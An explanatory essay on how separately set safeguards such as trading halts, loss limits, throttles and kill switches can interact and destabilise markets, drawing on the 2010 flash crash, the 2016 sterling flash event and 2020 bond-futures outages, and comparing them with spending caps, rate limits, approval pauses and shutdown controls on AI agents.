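# How independent safeguards on AI agents can destabilise one another: evidence from financial markets

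## What halts, throttles and kill switches do in markets and on AI agents

A safeguard is any automatic rule that stops, slows or shrinks activity when a measured danger sign passes a limit. Stock exchanges suspend trading in a share whose price moves too fast, trading firms cut off a program that is losing too much money, and companies that run AI agents cap what an agent may spend. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a chain of actions, such as orders or payments, without anyone approving each step. Usually a single firm or exchange chooses each rule to protect its own system. Markets have relied on such rules for decades, and in some episodes safeguards that each worked as designed seem to have made the whole market less stable. AI agents from different firms are beginning to deal with one another, and each firm likewise sets its own controls, so the evidence from markets may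 be relevant to them.

### Order books, market makers and arbitrage

Most shares trade through an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell that are waiting at each price. Suppose the offers to buy one company's shares are for 500 at $100.00, 500 at $99.90, 500 at $99.00 and 500 at $94.00. Someone then sells 800 shares at once, accepting whatever prices are offered. The first 500 sell for $100.00 and the other 300 for $99.90, so the price falls by 0.1%. This book has good liquidity, meaning people can buy or sell a lot without moving the price far.

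Now suppose that a single market maker had posted the two highest bids. A market maker is a firm that continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the small gap between its two prices. If it withdraws, the same sale of 800 shares meets bids of $99.00 and $94.00, and the last 300 shares sell for 6% less than the price a moment before. In 2010 US exchanges required market makers to keep quoting all day, but a "stub quote", such as a bid of one cent, technically met the requirement, according to the CFTC and SEC staffs' *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A market maker could therefore comply while providing almost no liquidity.

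The price of a share also depends on trading in other products whose value is linked to it. An index such as the S&P 500 tracks the combined value of a list of shares. An index future is a contract whose value follows the index up to a set date. An exchange-traded fund (ETF) on the index holds the shares in the index, and people trade the fund on an exchange like a share. The shares, the future and the ETF are claims on nearly the same thing, so when their prices differ, traders can profit by buying the cheaper one, selling the more expensive one and waiting for the prices to converge. This trade is called arbitrage, and it brings the prices back together.

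Arbitrage also carries a fall from one market to the next. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, selling pushed S&P 500 futures down about 3% in three minutes, and arbitrageurs who bought the futures and sold shares drove the main ETF on the index down 3% as well, according to the regulators' report as summarised in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Firms run this trade with programs that monitor many markets for price gaps and can send huge numbers of orders within microseconds. A rule that halts futures trading therefore also stops the arbitrage that keeps share and ETF prices in line with the futures.

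### Four properties of a safeguard

Safeguards differ much more than their names suggest. A useful comparison covers what each one measures, the threshold at which it acts, what it does, and how it resets.

A trading halt, or circuit breaker, is a temporary stop to trading in one security, one venue or a whole market, set off by a price move. The US market-wide version takes effect when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous day's close, according to the US investor guide *Stock market circuit breakers*. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes if it comes before 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The version for single shares forbids trades outside a band around the share's average price over the preceding five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not come back within 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes,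 so this halt, like the market-wide one, ends after a set time.

A halt can be based on trades that have not happened yet. The Chicago futures exchange CME has such a halt, called stop logic, for stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a given level. The CFTC and SEC staffs wrote in 2010 that stop logic paused trading when the last price would have triggered enough of these orders to push the price outside a fixed range, which was six points either way for the main S&P 500 future. On 6 May that year, the pause lasted five seconds.

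A throttle limits how many orders or requests a system accepts in a given time, regardless of price. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to limit the number of orders each member may send per second, so the limit resets almost at once. The companion rules for firms that trade by algorithm, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), use the same word for a much stricter control, which disables a system after a trading strategy has run a preset number of times and keeps it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The difference matters to other traders because a firm stopped by the first kind of throttle can return within a second, while a firm stopped by the second stays out until an employee acts.

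A firm's loss limit is based on what the firm has lost or stands to lose. Under the same European regulation, each firm sets its own risk limits according to its capital, strategy, experience and tolerance for risk, and its systems must block or cancel any order that would breach them. The limit resets when the position shrinks or when the firm's risk managers raise it. The firm can also let a particular blocked order through in exceptional circumstances, if the risk managers check it and a named person authorises it.

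A kill switch stops a system at once, and a person usually has to restart it. In trading, it cancels some or all of the orders that a firm has waiting at every venue. The trigger is often somebody's judgement that something has gone badly wrong, rather than a number. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, has advised that one decision by the firm should be enough to withdraw all its orders immediately, but also that a firm with a single master button should have gradual procedures around it to limit disorder in the market. These two aims conflict. A kill switch also doesn't reverse completed trades, so the firm still owns whatever it has just bought.

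### The counterparts on AI agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual AI agent as a large language model running in a loop. The model plans a step, uses a tool to act, observes the outcome, and repeats. The software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and can include checkpoints where a person must approve an action. Other safeguards are outside the agent, run by the payment company, marketplace or model provider whose service it uses. The same four properties describe all these safeguards, though the details vary by provider.

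| Safeguard on an AI agent | Nearest market safeguard | What it measures | Threshold | What it does | How it resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Firm's loss limit | Money the agent has spent on a task or in a period | A sum the owner sets | Refuses further spending | At the next period, or when the owner raises the cap |
| Rate limit | Order throttle | Requests, or amount of text, per minute | A quota the service provider sets | Refuses or delays the excess | By the clock, usually within minutes |
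| Automatic suspension of an account | A venue's suspension of a member | Signs of fraud, abuse or malfunction | A score or count the provider sets | Blocks everything the account does | After a review |
| Pause for human approval | Trading halt | The type or size of the next action | A list of sensitive actions, or a sum | Holds that action | When a person answers |
| Shutdown control | Trading kill switch | An operator's judgement, or an alarm | Whatever the operator regards as an emergency | Stops the agent at once | When a person restarts it |

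Some of these pairs match more closely than others. Rate limits and order throttles are nearly the same device. Spending caps and loss limits are less alike. An agent reaches a spending cap only through its own spending, but a firm's losses also depend on market prices, so other people's trades can push it to its loss limit even when it does nothing. An AI agent that holds assets whose price can fall may need a true loss limit, which would expose it to other people's trades in the same way.

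The trading halt and the pause for approval are the loosest match. Both give people time to think, but a trading halt stops everyone in that market at once, while an approval pause stops only one agent and lasts until a person answers. If a thousand agents meet something unusual in the same minute, the last request may wait a long time. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, thought it unlikely that firms could rely on a human check of every agent action, and raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches for trading by faulty AI models.

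Outside organised exchanges, there is often no central venue that could halt trading for everyone. Adrian (2026), writing for the European Central Bank's annual forum, suggested that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in private or fragmented markets than on exchanges, just as AI trading becomes faster and more widespread. Most of the controls under discussion would belong to single firms. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), which record the opinions of industry and academic members and not the Bank's policy, some members favoured predefined circuit breakers on particular high-risk AI systems. According to the Bank's minutes of the group's June meeting, one member also wanted kill switches for AI agents that steer the behaviour of large numbers of customers.

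### When one safeguard sets off another

Suppose the market maker in the earlier order book with four bids has a loss limit. Losses on another share trip the limit, and the market maker's systems cancel its bids at $100.00 and $99.90. The seller then tries to sell 800 shares. If the share has traded at about $100 for the last five minutes and its band is 5%, nobody may trade it below $95. The first 500 shares sell at $99.00, but the other 300 cannot sell at $94.00 because that price is outside the band. Unless the price moves back within 15 seconds, all trading in the share pauses for five minutes. If the market maker's bids had remained, the sale would have moved the price by ten cents. The loss limit and the trading halt both work as intended, but together they can cause an ordinary sale to stop trading in the share.

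Firms test each safeguard on the system it protects, but when it acts, it changes what every other safeguard measures. Two safeguards interact when the action of one, or the expectation that it will act, changes the value that the other measures. The interaction is destabilising when it moves that value towards the second safeguard's threshold, or when it leaves the wider system worse off than if the first safeguard had never acted. A safeguard can also interact with itself in this way. Some interactions are harmless or helpful. For example, a pause may give buyers time to return, which moves other firms' measurements away from their thresholds. The questions are when safeguards that each follow their own rule push one another towards stopping activity, how the damage compares with the danger they were meant to contain, and whether the same can happen among AI agents.

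Market rules keep safeguards separate so that someone is accountable for them. In the Federal Register's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), the US securities regulator placed a broker's risk controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, lists the integrity of trading and the stability of the financial system among the things the rule should protect. But the controls it names, such as order limits and preset capital and credit thresholds, apply to the broker's own orders and those of its customers.

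European law takes more account of how one firm's safeguards affect the rest of the market. Under the European Commission's rules for firms, a firm must be able to shut down a trading algorithm without creating disorderly conditions, and its monitoring must alert staff within five seconds when one of its algorithms trips a venue's circuit breaker. Firms must also adjust their risk limits as liquidity changes. That last duty is sensible for each firm, but it ties every firm's limits to liquidity, which other firms' safeguards can reduce. If firms tighten their limits when liquidity falls, one firm's withdrawal makes the next more likely. The Commission's rules for venues do not require them to publish the exact settings of their throttles and volatility controls, so a firm that wanted to test its own limits against everyone else's might not have the numbers.

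Reid and colleagues similarly conclude that when AI agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can address.

Two other problems look like interaction between safeguards but need separate treatment. One is harm caused by a fault in a single safeguard, such as a kill switch that leaves orders standing or a halt that trips on a wrong price. The owner can look for the fault by testing that safeguard alone. European venues must be able to cancel trades if their volatility controls malfunction, so regulators have clearly considered this kind of failure.

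Many agents can also make the same mistake. Breeden warned that AI agents which respond alike to the same triggers could amplify swings in a market under stress, and members of the Bank of England's consortium noted that failures could be correlated between firms even where their AI models differ. All of this could happen without safeguards. One test for interaction between safeguards is to imagine the same events with one working safeguard removed. If the damage shrinks, that safeguard was contributing to it. Real cases often involve both shared mistakes and interaction. For example, one bad data feed could make a hundred agents sell, and the selling could then trip fifty loss limits. Nobody can rerun a real crash without its safeguards, which is a large part of why people still argue about the causes.

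Interaction between safeguards can take at least five forms:

- Firms stop at different moments, and those still trading have to absorb the orders that the others no longer take.
- A halt in one market removes a price that firms elsewhere use to set their quotes, and they stop quoting too.
- A pause or throttle at one venue or provider sends the traffic to another that has less room for it.
- Traders who expect a halt act before it comes, and their trades push the price to the threshold.
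- A kill switch stops a system in the middle of its work and leaves others to deal with what is unfinished, as in the Bank of England consortium's example of a switch that shuts off one system and holds up payments across the financial system.

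## Firms that stop trading at different moments

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is the clearest case of firms withdrawing from a market one after another. It consisted of two collapses. S&P 500 futures fell about 5% in a few minutes and began to recover at 2:45 p.m. New York time. While the futures were recovering, several hundred shares and ETFs fell much further, some to a cent, before they recovered too. Private safeguards may have contributed to both collapses, but the evidence is much stronger for the shares than for the futures.

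### A large order in futures

Markets were already uneasy that day because of the European debt crisis. The main S&P 500 future, the E-mini, trades only on the Chicago exchange CME, so officials could reconstruct its entire order book. Gregg Berman, an SEC adviser who worked on the official inquiry, described it in a speech that October, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010). The book held bids for about 100,000 contracts in the morning but fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon.

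At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. According to the regulators' final report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next, even if the volume came from traders reselling what they had just bought from it. The trouble in futures began partly because the seller had not used a safeguard that limited the program by price or time. Berman noted that without such a limit, the order went through much faster than people might have expected, and long-term buyers could not keep up.

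Short-term traders bought some of the contracts, but they would not hold many. Kirilenko and colleagues used the trading records of every E-mini account to identify those that normally buy and sell all day without building up a large position. Together, these accounts never held more than 6,000 contracts net, against the 75,000 for sale. The researchers also separated the high-frequency traders, which did far more of the trading, from slower market makers. The high-frequency traders responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before, while the slower market makers' pattern changed. It is therefore hard to blame the fall in futures on fast traders suddenly behaving differently, and their normal capacity was tiny compared with the order.

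By 2:40 there were bids for only 15,000 contracts, and less than six minutes later there were bids for about 1,000. The price fell nearly 5% in the last three and a half minutes. Traders could not see most of this decline in bids because CME showed them only the bids within ten price steps of the last trade, or about 0.25%, and the bids closest to the price had been stable for most of the afternoon. The gap between the best bid and the best offer also stayed narrow while the price was falling quickly. A firm that used that gap to judge liquidity would have thought the market was fairly healthy until very late.

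US authorities later alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them in order to mislead other traders. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) tested this with order-book data accurate to the millisecond. It found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's alleged ones had little or no relation to where prices went next, and concluded that the fund's order and the poor state of the market were enough to explain the fall. Heavy message traffic alone does not seem to be enough to cause such a collapse, since CME handled even more on 9 August 2011, another very tense day, without one.

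### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 CME's stop logic paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, because the next stop-loss orders would have pushed the price down too far. During the pause, firms could enter, change and cancel orders, but nobody could trade. CME then restarted the market with the same kind of auction it uses to open each day. According to CME Group, the contract reopened with a bid of 1056.50 and rose more than 40 points, to 1097, within three minutes.

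The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, while the price was falling. It kept selling after the pause, while the price was rising, and sold the other 40,000 by 2:51. It sold more than twice as fast during the rise as during the fall, so the order alone cannot explain the path of the price, which also depended on buyers leaving and then coming back.

It is less clear that the pause brought them back. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in the main S&P 500 ETF started reaching the public data feed late at about the time the crash began, and that the delay kept growing. Once it reached 90 seconds, the rules required the reports to be labelled as late. The labels appeared shortly after the CME pause, and prices started to recover almost immediately. Traders may have pulled out because old prices looked current, and returned when the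 labels cleared up the confusion. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and tenuous, and accept that the pause may have been necessary for the data to be corrected. Berman's interviews are some evidence against it, at least for single shares, because most of the firms that supplied liquidity there used the exchanges' own data feeds instead of the public one.

### The collapse in single shares and funds

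Some securities linked to the futures still traded at extreme prices after the futures recovered. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. But the CFTC and SEC staffs reported in May 2010 that about 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price. About 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more were ETFs.

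Procter & Gamble was a less extreme case, but Berman found it harder to understand. Its shares were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later, with almost 500,000 traded in that minute. Berman calculated that about $25 million of buying at the 23% discount would have absorbed the selling. Nobody provided it, although Procter & Gamble is one of the largest companies in the United States and its shares rose by more than 25% in the next five minutes. A sudden drop might be due to bad news or a technical error, but when a fall takes several minutes, many firms have had time to buy and either chose not to or could not.

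To find out why, SEC teams of 20 or more people spent the summer interviewing market makers, high-frequency traders, brokers, fund managers and exchanges, including firms that had been party to many of the absurd trades. The firms said they were reaching their position, risk, loss and system limits, and that prices were moving too fast. They also doubted the prices on their screens. They could not go on trading if those prices were wrong, and did not necessarily want to even if they were right.

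The firms' reasons for stopping would have reinforced one another. A market maker that buys as prices fall uses up its position limit. When a competitor leaves, the remaining market makers absorb more of the selling and reach their limits sooner. The price also has to fall further to attract other buyers, which brings every firm closer to its loss limit. If the price falls implausibly fast, firms have another reason to suspect their data.

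Berman's main lesson was that many firms have their own version of a trading pause, and these pauses "don't all occur at the same time or in the same manner". He compared the market to a stadium, where everyone can see the field if the whole crowd stands or sits, but not if half of it stands. By then the SEC had approved a trial of pauses that stop trading in a share everywhere at once.

The interviews are good evidence that limits were involved, because they come from the firms that withdrew, but they don't show how much the limits mattered. Berman did not count how many firms had reached which limit, or separate automatic stops from decisions by frightened staff, and a firm explaining itself to its regulator might prefer to cite its risk limits rather than fear. The trading data are consistent with the interviews. A group of 17 high-frequency traders accounted for 40% to 50% of the dollar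 volume in shares that day, roughly the same proportion as usual. In the 15 minutes before 2:45 they shifted towards selling, along with the rest of the market, and their activity dropped considerably after 2:45, when the worst trades in single shares took place.

### Suspicion of the exchanges' own rules

Before the interviews, investigators suspected the exchanges more than the trading firms. Many US venues trade the same shares, and in 2010 they had different rules for handling sharp price moves. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had "liquidity replenishment points", price limits at which it slowed or paused automatic trading in a share so that more buyers or sellers could arrive. Other venues could keep trading the share at full speed. Some people thought impatient sellers had taken their orders to those venues, where there were fewer bids, and driven the price down there. Others thought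 the slower trading had helped, because NYSE attracted new buyers who absorbed some of the selling.

The other suspected cause was a rule known as self-help. US exchanges normally have to send an order to whichever exchange shows the best price. If an exchange repeatedly takes more than a second to respond, its rivals may stop sending orders to it. Two exchanges stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, a sister exchange of NYSE, in the minutes before 2:40. The suspicion was reasonable because almost all ETFs had their main listing on Arca, and ETFs had the most extreme falls. SEC chairman Mary Schapiro said early on that the exchanges' differing rules had made the disruption worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*.

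Procter & Gamble reached a slow-trading point at 2:45:52 and Accenture at 2:46:10, according to Lee, Cheng and Koh (2011) in the *Review of Futures Markets*, and Accenture's one-cent trades came about three minutes later. This timing is only weak evidence that the slow-trading points did harm. A falling price triggers them, so one would expect them to come before the low even if they were harmless.

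Berman said the investigators had expected to hear a lot about both rules but did not. The firms that had withdrawn liquidity generally said that self-help caused them no problems, because they used their own software to send orders directly to each exchange. They said the slow-trading points had not stopped them from trading either, but they noticed how many shares were reaching those points and took it as a sign of a very volatile market. A safeguard at NYSE could therefore have made a firm more nervous about trading anywhere, even without blocking its orders.

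In their final report, the CFTC and SEC staffs emphasised the shortage of buyers. Sell orders for individual stocks and ETFs, including many stop-loss orders from ordinary investors, met reduced buying interest, which pushed prices down further. *The Flash Crash* (Kulchania, 2013) provides some independent support by showing that NYSE's share of trades rose during the crash, as one would expect if other sources of liquidity had withdrawn. If slow trading on NYSE had mainly driven orders away, its share should have fallen, although an overall rise could hide a loss of orders in the particular stocks that it slowed.

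The exchanges' differing rules probably still made things worse for some shares and funds, though they would have done much less damage if the other exchanges had been full of bids. Unlike the firms in the interviews, an ordinary investor with a stop-loss order did not have their own routing software. Such an order could have ended up at an exchange with hardly any bids because NYSE was slow or because another exchange had stopped sending orders to Arca. Madhavan (2012) found in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* that measures of how widely trading was split between venues helped to explain the extreme price moves. According to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures*, NYSE maintained that the slow-trading points had been of real benefit, even as it retired them to make way for market-wide price limits.

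Both explanations involve safeguards that did damage by acting separately, so the choice between them matters less for the question of how safeguards interact. Slow-trading points and self-help are safeguards too, and each exchange applied them on its own. The dispute is over whether the trading firms' safeguards or the exchanges' did more damage.

### Broken links between venues

Later academic work has concentrated on the arbitrageurs. *The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) argues that arbitrage between venues broke down and made the crash worse. Normally arbitrageurs connect a large seller of futures in Chicago with buyers of the ETF and the shares. If the arbitrageurs stop trading, the seller has to rely on buyers in the futures market, and the price must fall further to attract enough of them.

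Prices for the same share or index drifted apart across venues just before the crash. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) describes unusually large gaps between venues some seconds beforehand, both in S&P 500 trading through the E-mini and the main ETF and in the 31 S&P 500 shares that crashed most heavily. For 3M, an industrial company, quotes on the BATS exchange moved away from quotes elsewhere right before the steep drop. *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* (Yueshen, INSEAD Knowledge) reports that the shares whose prices separated first were also the first to crash. The SEC's inquiry could easily have missed this because it generally grouped its data by the minute, and Berman acknowledged that it might have missed shorter events.

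E-mini prices recovered more slowly than the ETF's, and when the gap was widest, a trader could have bought the future for over 1% less than ETF buyers were bidding. Arbitrageurs would ordinarily compete to take such a profit. Yueshen estimates that their absence cost the fund that was selling futures between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the value of its order.

Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. A price gap between venues shows that arbitrage was failing, but not why. The arbitrageurs may have reached their own loss limits or stopped trusting their data, like the market makers in Berman's interviews. A technical fault in the connections between markets would produce the same price gap. This would be a case of safeguards interacting only under the first two explanations.

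Arbitrage may also have done harm while it was working. Ben-David, Franzoni and Moussawi (2012) found signs that ETFs helped carry the shock from futures to shares. Both findings can be true if arbitrage worked in the first minutes after 2:32 and weakened just before the steepest part of the fall. Working arbitrage spreads the effect of a big sale over many markets, so each falls a little. When it stops, prices fall much further in the market where the seller is trading. A firm that switches off its arbitrage program because prices look strange therefore protects itself but makes the distortion worse for everyone else.

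### Five firms with five thresholds

A small calculation shows how much it can matter that firms stop trading separately. Five firms each buy 100 units from sellers for every 1% that the price falls, so together they absorb 500 units per 1%. The first firm stops trading when the price has fallen 4%, and the others stop at 5%, 6%, 7% and 8%.

An order to sell 1,900 units lowers the price by 3.8%, which is within every firm's limit, so no firm stops trading. An order of 2,100 units, only about a tenth larger, lowers the price by 4.2%, and the most cautious firm stops. If the other four firms then have to absorb the whole order, the price has to fall by 5.25%, which is past the next firm's limit.

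| Firms still buying | Units they absorb per 1% fall | Fall needed to absorb 2,100 units | Who stops as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 500 | 4.2% | The firm with the 4% limit |
| Four | 400 | 5.25% | The firm with the 5% limit |
| Three | 300 | 7% | The firms with the 6% and 7% limits |
| One | 100 | 21% | The firm with the 8% limit |
| None | 0 | No price is low enough | |

The smaller order lowers the price by 3.8%, and the slightly larger one leaves the market with no buyers. If the most cautious firm had set its limit at 5%, the larger order would have moved the price by 4.2% and all five firms would have stayed. By choosing 4%, that firm reduced the order size that can drive out every buyer from 2,500 units to 2,000, and it could not have known this from its own books.

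If a joint pause at 4% replaces the first private stop, trading stops for the seller as well as the buyers. By then the firms have bought 2,000 units, and the seller has 100 left. If all five firms return after the pause and measure further falls from the new price, the last 100 units lower the price by another 0.2%, for a total fall of 4.2%. If someone else arrives during the pause and buys the 100 units, the price need not fall any further.

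Giving all five firms the same 4% limit would not help. Every buyer would leave at once while the seller carried on, so the market would be without buyers sooner than before. A joint pause works in this example because it also stops the selling, and because the firms return together with their limits reset. If they kept measuring from the original price, the most cautious firm would have to leave again as soon as trading resumed.

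The example assumes that the seller does not slow down or give up as the price falls, that no bargain hunters appear, and that firms that have stopped stay out. Real firms also use several kinds of limits and measure them from different starting points. The most important simplification is that the table makes the remaining firms absorb all 2,100 units, as if each departing firm sold everything it had bought. The result is very different if firms keep what they have bought when they stop. The five firms then absorb 2,000 units by the time the price has fallen 4%, the remaining four absorb the last 100, and the total fall is 4.25%. In this version, the market can absorb 3,000 units before the last firm stops.

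Real markets are somewhere between the two versions. The E-mini's short-term traders were not willing to hold more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they must have quickly resold most of what they bought. The high-frequency traders in shares were selling more than they bought before 2:45. Both facts suggest that real markets are closer to the harsher version, though nobody has measured how much of the selling on 6 May came from firms reselling what they had just bought.

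The same distinction applies to AI agents. If several firms' agents buy assets under loss limits, and one sells its holdings when it reaches its limit, the others face its selling on top of the original selling, as in the table. A spending cap is less dangerous in this respect. An agent that reaches its cap stops buying, which leaves more for the others to absorb, but the cap doesn't make it sell what it already holds.

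## Halts that remove a price other firms depend on

A market maker with plenty of money and no losses can still stop quoting because a market it was watching has paused. Most firms value a currency or a fund by adjusting a price from a busier market, rather than working out the value from scratch every millisecond. A reference price is a price in one market that firms use to set their quotes in another. For example, the price of S&P 500 futures is a reference price for dealers in ETFs on the same index.

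Suppose heavy selling trips a halt in market A. A stops producing new prices, so firms that rely on them to quote in market B have only an old one. Under their own safeguards, these firms bid lower or cancel their bids until a new price arrives. Sellers in B then find fewer buyers, and the price there falls further than it would have from the selling alone.

The harm depends partly on how long the halt lasts. A currency dealer's program might quote one hundredth of a cent either side of the futures price, make that gap ten times wider once the futures price is more than two seconds old, and cancel all its quotes after five seconds. A one-second pause in futures would not affect this dealer's customers, but a ten-second pause would leave them without quotes for about five seconds. If most dealers had chosen similar settings, nearly all the bids in the market would disappear together.

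A market's price can become less useful to other firms even while trading continues. Cespa and Foucault (2014), in *Illiquidity Contagion and Liquidity Crashes*, modelled dealers who learn about the value of one asset from the price of another. When the first asset becomes less liquid, its price is a poorer guide to value. Dealers in the second asset are then less sure what it is worth and demand a bigger discount before they buy. That makes the second asset's price a poorer guide for dealers in the first. In the model, this loop can turn a small drop in liquidity into a very large one. A halt is an extreme case, because the halted price contains no new information until trading resumes.

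Dealers also use the reference market to hedge. A bank that has just bought pounds from a client can sell sterling futures so that it loses little if the pound falls further. A futures halt therefore removes both the prices the bank relies on and its way of limiting risk. A second source of prices would replace the lost price information, but the bank would still need another way to hedge.

### The fall in sterling on 7 October 2016

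Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell about 9% against the dollar in under a minute, then regained most of that within ten minutes. It was early morning in Asia, when few people trade sterling. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and staff at the Bank of England both investigated the episode. They relied heavily on records from the Thomson Reuters platform, a major venue for spot trading (buying and selling currency for immediate exchange).

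| London time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 00:06 to 00:07 | About £60 million of orders to buy and sell were waiting within ten price levels of the best quotes |
| 00:07:03 to 00:07:11 | Sterling fell from $1.2600 to $1.2494 as £252 million traded on the platform, mostly because sellers accepted whatever bids were there |
| About 00:07:14 | The gap between bids and offers, steady until then, began to change |
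| 00:07:15 | CME paused trading in sterling futures for ten seconds, with the pound down 1.8% since 00:07:00 |
| About 00:07:17 | Almost no orders to buy sterling were left |
| The next half minute | Trades took place at prices far apart from one another |
| Shortly after 00:09 | Orders to buy, which had come back for a while, dropped sharply again |
| About 00:09:30 | The order book began to refill |

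The market coped well with the first burst of selling. The £252 million that traded in eight seconds was about four times the value of the orders waiting a minute earlier, so buyers must have kept posting new bids as sellers used up the old ones. Sinclair (2019), in *Anatomy of flash events*, noted that this orderly phase lasted about 15 seconds, long enough for many thousands of trades, and that traders with detailed data feeds could see what was happening and react. The market broke down within two or three seconds of the futures pause.

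That timing is suggestive, but it is weak evidence of cause because the fall itself triggered the safeguard, as also happened with the New York Stock Exchange's slow-trading points in 2010. The gap between bids and offers had also begun to change about a second earlier. A ten-second pause can't by itself explain why buyers disappeared again after 00:09, unless dealers stayed nervous after futures reopened or futures trading was interrupted again.

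BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) describes the pause as one step in a longer sequence of events. Banks hedging their options positions had to sell more sterling as it fell, and stop-loss orders added to the selling. According to the summary quoted in Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound*, these pressures appear to have contributed to the stop in futures trading and to the exhaustion of liquidity on the main spot platform. Both then encouraged further withdrawal by firms "reliant on data from those venues". Only the futures stop was a safeguard; the spot platform had run short of bids, which might have happened even if futures had kept trading.

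BIS also thought the staff on duty in Asia made things worse because they had less experience of sterling and lower risk limits than their colleagues in London. A low limit and the lack of a futures price each gave a dealer a reason to leave the market. BIS found little, if any, hard evidence of a typing error or market abuse but did not rule either out.

CME defended its pauses after a sharp fall in stock index futures two years later. It said that during several ten-second pauses it had accepted orders with a stated price limit and rejected orders that demanded immediate execution, which gave buyers time to arrive (investingLive, *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures*, 2018). CME may well be right about its own market. But a currency dealer trying to hedge immediately by selling futures during such a pause would have its orders rejected, and the harm would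 appear in the spot market, where CME would have no particular reason to look for it.

### How much of the fall the selling can explain

If the pause made the fall worse, the pound should have dropped further than the amount of selling would normally push it. Noss, Pedace and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The October 2016 sterling flash episode*, a Bank of England working paper. They used past movements in the exchange rate to estimate how far the price usually moves when sell orders exceed buy orders by a given amount. Their method allows for traders who split a large order into many small ones, which is common in currency markets.

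The observed selling should have lowered the pound by between 1.03% and 2.87%, depending on the model's settings. The 1.8% fall up to 00:07:15 is within that range, but the fall up to 00:07:17 is outside it. The highest estimate accounts for only about a third of the whole drop.

The researchers wrote only that the extra fall "might support" the idea that the futures pause amplified the move. In a shorter account, *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace listed the pause alongside the withdrawal of market makers and the lower risk limits of the staff on duty, and said it was difficult to know how much weight to give each explanation.

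That caution seems right, because the calculation shows that buyers were missing but not why they left. Low risk limits would have produced the same unexplained fall as a missing futures price. The Thomson Reuters platform also handles only 5% to 10% of spot trading between sterling and the dollar, so there may have been heavier selling elsewhere that the researchers could not see.

Researchers at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, studied a different part of the market. *Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (Schroeder, Allan and colleagues, 2018) examines about 30,000 private currency derivatives trades made during the crash. Most of these derivatives are forwards, which are agreements to exchange currencies later at a price fixed now. Dealers normally trade with one another to pass on the risk of their clients' trades, and this accounts for 61% of the market. During the 21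 minutes of the crash, that share fell to 2%, and dealers could hedge only 31% of what they traded with clients. The cost of buying and then selling again rose to about 60 times its usual level.

The FCA team then tested for Cespa and Foucault's loop by checking whether changes in returns, volatility and trading costs in the derivatives market helped to predict changes in the spot market a moment later, and the reverse. They found that each market helped to predict the other. *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (FCA, 2018) estimates that the loop made illiquidity in the spot market 12% worse. This is decent evidence that dealers' dependence on one another's markets spread the damage, but the estimated effect on spot trading is modest. The evidence also concerns private derivatives, not CME's futures, so it doesn't establish how much the ten-second pause contributed.

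### Outages on ordinary days

Halts happen during crashes, so their effects are hard to separate from those of the crash. A technical failure that removes a reference price on a calm day avoids this problem.

Eurex, the exchange for futures on euro-area government bonds, broke down for several hours on 14 April and again on 1 July 2020 because of faulty software from a supplier. In *Outages in sovereign bond markets*, Kerssenfischer and Helmus compared trading in the bonds themselves during the failures with trading just before and after, and on the same weekday a week earlier and a week later. Trading in German, French, Italian and Spanish bonds dropped. Firm quotes for German bonds almost disappeared from the main platform where dealers trade with one another. The few German bonds that did trade were priced at least as far from their normal relationship to one another as at the peak of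 the market turmoil of March 2020.

The records identified the traders, so the researchers could also see what each group had lost. Dealers withdrew the most, but their remaining trades were mostly at fair prices. They evidently still had a good idea of what bonds were worth but lacked a way to hedge. Investment funds and other clients then had to trade directly with each other, often at badly wrong prices. Losing the futures price seems to have hurt these clients more than losing the hedge.

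Price estimates from three separate data providers went stale as soon as futures trading stopped, which suggests that all three used futures prices as an input. A firm that subscribed to all three as a precaution would have lost them together. Failures of bond trading platforms, however, had little effect on futures. A halt in futures can therefore do far more damage elsewhere than a halt of the same length in bonds.

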